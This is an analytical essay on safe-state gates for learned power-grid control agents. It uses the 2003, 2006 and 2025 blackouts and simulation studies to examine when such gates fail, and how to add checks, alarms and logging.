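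TenneT says its pilots must test control, protection, handover, return to normal and reliability, among other things. If a remedy needs five independent parts and each works 99% of the time, the probability q that the remedy fails is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 0.05. Spreading a booster over several sites reduces the risk from a single failed unit, which Amprion's *Dezentraler Netzbooster in der Region Bayerisch-Schwaben (Ad-hoc-Maßnahme)* (2026) lists as a benefit of its design. It doesn't help if one communications fault disables every site.

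A learned agent that acts every five minutes is too slow to trigger such a response. Its gate could still check at each step that the battery has enough charge and working communications. If either check failed, the gate would apply the permanent limit again and call the agent.

In France, RTE has developed adaptive zone automata, computers that each monitor a small part of the regional network. When a line overloads, the automaton triggers a correction, such as curtailing a wind farm, switching a line or charging a battery. This avoids curtailing wind farms in advance for an overload that may never occur. The system resembles a loading gate followed by a fast controller, although the automaton chooses its actions by optimization rather than with a learned policy.

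### Rare, very large losses

Many operators distrust this kind of calculation because a few enormous blackouts may account for most of the damage. Suppose a typical failure costs 50 million euros, but one in a hundred grows into a national blackout costing 20 billion. The average damage is then about 250 million euros, and the break-even q falls from 0.4 to 0.08. If one failure in thirty grows that large, the break-even q falls to 0.03. An operator whose corrective action fails 5% of the time should wait if the rate is one in a hundred, but act beforehand if it is one in thirty. No grid has had enough national blackouts to establish which rate is right.

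A good record wouldn't be conclusive either. With p at 0.0001 per hour and q at 0.05, a failed correction occurs about once in 23 years. Even if q were twice as high, the operator would have a 42% chance of going ten years without one.

Researchers in probabilistic reliability reply that the N-1 criterion doesn't avoid these judgements. It treats a likely outage and a very unlikely one alike as long as both are on the list. Their alternative doesn't have to rely on averages alone. GARPUR, a European research project of the 2010s, proposed minimising expected cost while also limiting the probability of unacceptable outcomes:

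> choose the action with the lowest expected cost for which the chance of an unacceptable outcome is at most ε

Suppose the operator counts any failed correction as unacceptable and sets ε at one in a million per hour, or about once in 114 years. If p is 0.0001, q can be at most 0.01. A corrective action that fails 5% of the time would be too unreliable, even though it costs less on average in the original example. The operator would have to act beforehand or make the correction more reliable.

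Calculating the limit still requires an estimate of p, but not the cost of a national blackout. An operator can measure q without waiting for real outages by testing the battery, its communications and the handover. About 300 successful tests in a row would support a failure rate below 1% with 95% confidence. Those tests would have to include storm conditions, because a communications link that works on a calm day may fail together with the line.

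## What can go wrong when a step is skipped

A gate should stay shut only if nothing will happen in the next five minutes that the agent could have prevented. It can wrongly stay shut because it measures the wrong quantity, because its data are old or false, or because the grid changes before the next check. It can also open too late for a remedy that takes several steps, and then call an agent that was never trained to prepare for trouble. Three large blackouts show how these errors could arise on real grids. None of those grids had a gate, so the statements below about what a gate would have reported are inferences from the investigators' findings.

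### Ohio, 14 August 2003: no alarms, no live model

About 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power in the August 2003 blackout, which began in the area of FirstEnergy, a utility in northern Ohio. The US–Canada Power System Outage Task Force (2004) found in its *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout in the United States and Canada* that FirstEnergy's alarm software had stopped working at 14:14, and that nobody in the control room knew for more than an hour. Operators rely on alarms to pick out the few readings that matter among thousands, and FirstEnergy's operators took the absence of alarms to mean that the grid was calm. When a neighbouring company phoned about a line that had briefly tripped, the operators had no alarm to confirm it.

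Contingency analysis should have caught the problem, but FirstEnergy's operators didn't run it that afternoon. The regional coordinator, the Midwest ISO, depended on a state estimator, a program that works out the condition of the whole grid from incomplete measurements. An analyst had switched off its automatic five-minute runs to fix a data error and forgot to switch them back on. The coordinator had no reliable results for most of the time between 12:15 and 16:04.

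Meanwhile, three important lines sagged into trees:

| Time | Line | Loading when it tripped (share of emergency rating) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15:05 | Chamberlin–Harding | 44% |
| 15:32 | Hanna–Juniper | 88% |
| 15:41 | Star–South Canton | 93% |

A thermal limit is valid only if the ground below the line is clear, and the ground below these lines wasn't. A gate with a threshold of 0.95 would have classified each line as safe until that line failed. The gate would probably have opened only when smaller lines nearby became overloaded, roughly half an hour before the uncontrolled cascade began at 16:05. The Task Force believed that cutting off about 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron would have worked at that point, but a topology agent can't do that.

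A contingency gate would have done better if its model had correctly shown which lines were in service. The investigators' simulations showed that the grid could withstand a single failure just before 15:05 but not after the first line tripped, so the gate would have opened an hour before the cascade. It wouldn't have mattered that the limit ignored the trees, because the N-1 test simulates the loss of a line whatever the cause. But the coordinator's model no longer showed the correct status of the lines, and a contingency gate running on that model could have kept reporting a secure grid.

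The model can also be wrong. *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), from the electricity research institute EPRI, describes a 2023 blackout in Brazil. The operator's software misrepresented how inverter-based plants, such as solar and wind farms, would behave, so control-room staff didn't know about the risk. One 500 kV line tripped, and the resulting cascade cut off power to about 30 million people. An attacker who falsifies measurements can create the same false impression of safety.

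### Germany, 4 November 2006: an action nobody simulated

The German operator E.ON Netz had agreed to switch off a double 380 kV line over the river Ems so that a cruise ship could pass underneath. The shipyard then asked to bring the passage forward by three hours. UCTE, the association of continental European grid operators at the time, reconstructed what followed in its *Final Report: System Disturbance on 4 November 2006* (2007). E.ON Netz accepted the new time but told its neighbours only at about 19:00 that evening, too late for a proper joint security check. At 21:38 its dispatchers switched off the line, relying on experience rather than a full N-1 calculation for the conditions at that hour, and the grid was no longer N-1 secure.

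The weak point was a line between Landesbergen, in E.ON Netz's grid, and Wehrendorf, in the grid of its neighbour RWE. The line's protection had lower settings at RWE's end. RWE treated 1,795 A as the safe limit, and its end tripped at 2,100 A. E.ON Netz's dispatchers didn't take these settings into account.

Shortly after 22:00, the current on this line rose. The dispatchers decided to join two busbars at Landesbergen, expecting this to lower the current by about 80 A. They didn't simulate the action first or agree it with RWE. When they joined the busbars at 22:10, the current rose by 67 A instead, and the line tripped within seconds. Other lines followed across the continent, the European grid split into three parts, and more than 15 million households lost power.

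Whether a threshold gate would have opened depends on the limit in its settings. A current of 1,900 A is 0.90 of the 2,100 A at which the line tripped, so a gate set to open at 0.95 would have stayed shut. The gate would have opened if it had used RWE's safe limit, because the current was 1.06 of that. A contingency gate would have been open from 21:38, half an hour before the collapse, as long as it included the outage of this line or the line's true settings.

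Opening a gate would not have been enough, though. The dispatchers already knew that the line was in trouble, and their remedy, joining the busbars, caused the trip. Most of the grid agents described earlier simulate an action before carrying it out, which would probably have ruled out that remedy. A contingency check on the planned switch-off would have helped even earlier. A gate that checks only the present state can't do this, because it registers a planned outage only after the line is off.

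### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025: loading fell and voltage rose

The third blackout came from high voltage, which line loading doesn't measure. Generators disconnected because of it, and that pushed the voltage higher still. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), the investigation page of the European association of transmission operators, calls the blackout the first of its kind.

Operators had seen signs of trouble since the morning. According to the investigators' timeline in *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (Gouverneur, 2025), the voltage began to vary noticeably at 10:30 but stayed within the normal range. After noon, power and voltage swung back and forth in two episodes of oscillation, a local one at 0.63 cycles per second and one between regions at 0.21. According to EPRI, the voltage at one stage changed by about 45 kV in five minutes, which is the time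 between two checks of a typical grid gate. Some large consumers lost their connection. Red Eléctrica, the Spanish operator, says that transformers serving the railway company Adif disconnected while voltages on the transmission grid were in range, and calls this a possible prelude to what came later.

The Spanish and French operators followed an agreed procedure to reduce the oscillations. They switched more lines into service, reduced the flow from Spain to France, and set the direct-current link between the two countries to carry a fixed amount of power. *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), ENTSO-E's slides accompanying the report, states that these measures damped the oscillations but also reduced the load on lines and raised the voltage.

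This happens because a line both produces and uses reactive power, the part of alternating-current power that supports voltage. Production depends mainly on the voltage, while consumption rises with the square of the current I:

> net reactive power from the line = production − 3 × I² × X

X is the reactance of the line, which measures how strongly it opposes changes in current. A line about 100 km long might have a limit of 2,000 A and a reactance of 30 ohms, and produce 60 Mvar of reactive power. At 1,000 A it uses 90 Mvar, so it absorbs a net 30 Mvar. At 500 A it uses 22.5 Mvar, so it supplies a net 37.5 Mvar, which pushes the voltage up. A loading gate would classify this change as an improvement because the loading has fallen from 0.50 to 0.25.

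Spain had shunt reactors, coils that lower the voltage by absorbing surplus reactive power, but operators had to connect them by hand. They had disconnected some when the voltage dipped during the oscillations. At 12:32, only about 58% of the reactor capacity was in service, and operators didn't have time to connect the rest. Renewable plants didn't adjust their reactive power to the voltage, and some conventional plants absorbed less than the rules required. Red Eléctrica (2025) argues that reactors cannot replace the continuous control that those plants were required to provide. The UK Energy Research Centre's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) quotes the final report as naming ineffective voltage control as the key phenomenon.

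The collapse took less than half a minute. At 12:32:57, a transformer near Granada disconnected 355 MW of generation. Larger trips disconnected about another 1,650 MW between 12:33:16 and 12:33:18. By 12:33:21, the peninsula had lost its alternating-current links to France and Morocco. Automatic load shedding, which disconnects consumers when the frequency falls, started but couldn't stop the collapse. EPRI warns that such schemes can make an overvoltage worse.

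A threshold gate would probably have stayed shut throughout. The final report doesn't list overloaded lines among the causes, and the measures against the oscillations reduced loadings. The usual contingency gate would probably have stayed shut too. The trade publication Digital Substation reports that the operators' calculations had shown that the system was N-1 secure that morning.

A simple voltage threshold might also have failed. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* reports that at 12:32:00 the voltage was below 420 kV, with no notable oscillations. The Granada transformer tripped with 417.9 kV on its transmission side, below the Spanish limit of 435 kV, so a check on the transmission voltage would not have detected a problem. Many plants had protection settings that didn't meet the requirements or suit the grid, and a model that assumed compliance would not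 have accounted for them either.

ENTSO-E and EPRI disagree about how alarming the voltages were that morning. ENTSO-E says they stayed in the operational range after the measures, while EPRI says they had risen into the emergency range at several places. The two may partly be defining these ranges differently, because Spain allowed up to 435 kV where other European countries use 420 kV. Iberdrola and Endesa, two large Spanish electricity producers, paid for EPRI's review, and the behaviour of power plants was one of the things in dispute.

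High voltage can cause a blackout on a quiet grid too. EPRI mentions one in North Macedonia in May 2025, when high voltage at night tripped transformer protection. A night with every line loaded at 0.3 is unsafe if nothing can absorb the reactive power from those lightly loaded lines, even though it is the easiest case for a loading gate.

### Too fast for the next check, too late for the remedy

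In Spain, 24 seconds passed between the first large trip and the loss of the links to France and Morocco. A gate that runs every 300 seconds has an 8% chance of running during a period that short, and even then the agent it called could hardly have done anything useful. Protection equipment and automatic voltage control have to handle events this fast, and a gate can only check beforehand whether those systems are ready.

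People can also change the grid faster than the checks run. EPRI counts more than 100 manual switching actions that affected voltage on the morning of the Iberian blackout, or about one every 2.4 minutes if spread evenly over four hours. Control rooms typically run contingency analysis every five or ten minutes, so several actions can happen between runs. A gate should therefore run again after every switching action, whether a person or the agent did it.

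A different problem arises when the remedy is slow. The tank in the third view overflowed because its pump took four steps to start, and topology changes can cause the same kind of delay if the agent may change only one substation per step. Suppose a better layout requires changes at five substations and brings no relief until all five are done. If the loading rises by r per step and the full change takes k steps, the gate must open at a threshold δ for which

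> δ + k × r ≤ 1

With r = 0.04 and k = 5, the threshold can't be higher than 0.80. A gate at 0.95 would leave time for only one change before the line reached its limit. The line would pass 1.0 by the third change and could trip around the fifth. A fixed threshold doesn't adjust for the number of changes the remedy needs, so one that works for a single split fails for a larger rearrangement.

The intermediate layouts can also be worse than the starting point. An agent that simulates only one step ahead may reject the first change, even though the completed plan would solve the problem. It needs to simulate the whole sequence, including what would happen if an outage occurred halfway through.

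### An agent that has practised only emergencies

A loading gate also keeps calm states out of the agent's training. If an operator later adds a contingency test, the gate will call the agent when the grid's busiest line is at 0.60, and the agent will have had little practice preparing for an outage from such a state.

Peter and Korkali (2024), in *Robust Defense Against Extreme Grid Events Using Dual-Policy Reinforcement Learning Agents*, train two policies instead. A critical policy acts when the maximum loading is above a threshold, and a general policy acts the rest of the time, so the agent doesn't skip calm periods. The combined agent did far better than no agent in tests on a 14-substation grid with demand raised by 25% and an opponent that attacked lines at every step.

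This doesn't show that practice in calm states helped. Peter and Korkali didn't compare the pair with the critical policy alone, and their reward is much higher for inaction than for even a small change, so the general policy may have learned mainly to do nothing. The agent also scored 95.1 after one initial line failure and 99.1 after five, which is odd because a grid with five missing lines should be harder to save. I would want an explanation before relying on the comparison.

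### How agents fail in simulation

*Fault Detection for Agents on Power Grid Topology Optimization* (Lehna, Hassouna and colleagues, 2024) examined what happens just before a simulated blackout. It compared three agents on the 118-substation grid from the 2022 competition. The first never acted. The second, Senior, was a learned agent that acted when the maximum loading reached 0.95. The third, *HUGO*, also looked for sturdier layouts when the loading was between 0.85 and 0.95. Each agent ran 1,662 simulated weeks ten times with different random events. The agent that never acted failed in 99% of its runs, Senior in 70% and *HUGO* in 69%.

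That gave 39,635 failures. The team compared the state of the grid one step before each failure with its state at the start of the week, and an algorithm sorted the failures into five groups:

| Main feature of the group | Never acts | Senior | *HUGO* agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Many changed substations | 10% | 61% | 58% |
| Disconnected lines | 56% | 12% | 12% |
| Lower demand | 26% | 19% | 22% |
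| Higher flows on lines | 7% | 7% | 7% |
| Much higher generation | 1% | 1% | 1% |

The learned agents reduced failures with many disconnected lines from 9,225 to about 1,400 each. Most of their remaining failures happened on grids they had rearranged, but this doesn't show that the rearrangements caused the blackouts. An agent that survives longer has more time to change substations, and the failures on rearranged grids had the longest median survival, about 1.7 days. That group also includes 1,573 failures of the agent that never acts.

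The loadings are more useful for judging a gate. One step before failure, the median maximum loading was 1.11, and in three-quarters of cases it was at least 1.03. A gate with a threshold of 0.95 would have been open in all of those cases. A gate that never opened therefore can't explain most of these failures, though one that opened too late might. But the lowest maximum loading was 0.61, so at least one grid went from a state that would be classed as safe under nearly every published threshold to a blackout in five minutes.

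About one in ten failures (4,057) followed an attack on the line between substations 21 and 22. Losing that line overloads its neighbours and starts a cascade in fewer than three steps. Lehna and colleagues call this a design error in the test grid and suggest letting agents disconnect some demand.

The team also trained programs to predict failures. The best, a decision-tree method called LightGBM, predicted whether a grid would survive or was one, three or five steps from failure. It picked the right one of these four outcomes in 82% of cases and distinguished survival from failure in 87%. Its accuracy at distinguishing survival from failure was also 87% on separate scenarios supplied by RTE.

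Five steps last 25 minutes, which is enough time for several topology actions, but predictions that far ahead were much less certain. For grids five steps from failure, the program's average predicted probability of survival was 38%, partly because a sudden attack can bring down a grid that looks healthy. Of the program's 30 most useful inputs, 16 counted how long particular lines had already been overloaded. Much of its predictive accuracy therefore comes from detecting overloads that a loading gate would also detect.

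Lehna and colleagues suggest using such predictions instead of a fixed threshold to decide when an agent should act. Their results support this only for stressed grids, because the surviving examples in their data came from moments with high maximum loadings. The program is untested on calm grids, where a loading gate is most likely to miss something.

### Checking more before doing nothing

Simulating the do-nothing action is the most direct safeguard, and some gates already do it. The simulation should run for at least as long as the slowest remedy takes and include the outages that matter. It won't cover anything the model leaves out. Grid2Op handles voltage control separately from the agent's task, so a do-nothing forecast in that simulator would be a poor test of the conditions that brought down the Iberian grid.

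A second safeguard is to add further measures to the gate:

hₜ is 0 only if, at time t, ρ_max and the N-1 loading are below their thresholds, every voltage is within limits by a margin and has changed little since the last check, enough automatic voltage control is in reserve, the measurements are recent, and the calculations have finished. If any of these conditions fails, hₜ is 1.

The rate of change and the reserve matter because the voltage itself looked acceptable a minute before the Iberian collapse. Enlit, a trade publication, reports that the investigation similarly advised operators to keep effective margins of fast reactive power and set alarms suited to rapid voltage changes. The last test would have detected that the state estimator was idle in 2003.

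Each added test brings its own false alarms. If five tests each fail wrongly in 1% of calm steps, and do so independently, at least one fails in 1 − 0.99⁵ = 4.9% of those steps, which is about 14 calls on a calm day.

The gate also has to pass each problem to an operator or system that can solve it. An agent trained to reduce line loadings shouldn't handle high voltage, since it might switch in another line and raise the voltage further. A high-voltage warning should go to an operator or to automatic equipment that can connect a reactor. The agent also shouldn't act on stale data, and the measurements should be restored first.

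### A limit on idle time

If a gate's input freezes at 0.70, the gate will report a safe grid all day. A limit on idle time forces a review after, for example, 12 skipped steps in a row, or at most 24 times a day.

Calling the agent at every forced review would be risky. Van der Sar and colleagues found that agents often did harm when a low threshold triggered them on calm grids. The review should instead run a slower, wider check with data from a second source, and call the agent only if that check finds a problem the agent can fix. The limit protects against frozen data and slow changes, but not against a collapse that takes seconds.

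### Warning a person

The 2021 L2RPN competition tested whether an agent could recognise that it needed help. Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2022) expected people to remain in charge of real grids, so in *Learning to run a power network with trust* they asked for an agent that would warn an operator ahead of time when it had little confidence in its own actions. Each alarm reduced the attention budget mentioned earlier, so an agent that warned constantly would have none left when it needed help.

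An alarm based on the agent's confidence is hard to combine with a gate, because an agent that the gate hasn't called proposes no action and so has no confidence to report. A separate program would have to raise the alarm, and it would have to run at every step, including the skipped ones. The failure predictor of Lehna and colleagues could do this, but its 87% accuracy makes it seem more reliable than it is.

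Suppose a grid has 100 stressed steps a week and fails once in ten weeks. Suppose also that the program wrongly flags 13% of safe steps and misses 13% of the steps just before a failure. Over those ten weeks, it raises about 130 false alarms and about four correct ones, in the five steps before the failure. Only 3% of its alarms are right, and the share would be lower on real grids, which fail much less often. This problem did not arise in the test data because half of the examples came from grids about to fail.

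A designer could require several warnings in a row before the system alerts anyone, which would remove many false alarms but use up some of the 25 minutes. The message should name the area and the quantity at risk, because an operator can do more with "voltage rising near Granada, little reserve left" than with a probability of failure.

The alarm system needs its own check, because in 2003 a failed one showed no alarms, just as a working one does when nothing is wrong. A regular signal confirming that the system is running would solve this, as long as someone notices when the signal stops.

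### Recording what the gate skipped

Many systems log actions in detail and keep little about the steps in which nothing happened. For a gated agent, those are most of the steps. A useful record of a skipped step would contain:

- the measurements and the time at which each was taken;
- the result of every test in the gate and the threshold in force;
- the version of the model and the forecast;
- the action that the agent would have chosen.

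The program gets the last item by running the agent in the background without carrying out the actions it chooses. Engineers can then replay the skipped steps in a simulator, as suggested earlier for learned boundaries.

Storage is not an obstacle to recording observations. Lehna and colleagues count 4,295 variables in one observation of their 118-substation grid. At four bytes per variable, recording an observation every five minutes would take about 1.8 gigabytes a year.

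An expert quoted in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand* (Wilden, 2026) says that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system read, what it did and why. This is one person's judgement, not a survey finding, but investigators would need that information after a blackout. Explaining why a system did nothing is even harder if nobody kept the inputs. *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'* (Walton, 2026) reports that the state's regulators see new risks to critical infrastructure in the increasing use of AI to manage utilities.

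In December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies from several countries published similar advice in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers and devices that control physical equipment. The agencies advise operators to understand the risks of AI, consider whether a particular use is justified, set up governance and testing, and build in human oversight and ways to fail safely. They say people remain responsible for safety and advise against letting large language models make safety decisions.

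The guidance calls for oversight but doesn't set a threshold or prescribe a test for a safe-state gate. Oversight of such a gate has to cover decisions to do nothing as well as the agent's actions. An operator who approves every switching action but never reviews the steps the agent skips oversees only a small part of what the system decides. A fail-safe design also needs more than an off switch, because doing nothing is not a safe fallback on a stressed grid.
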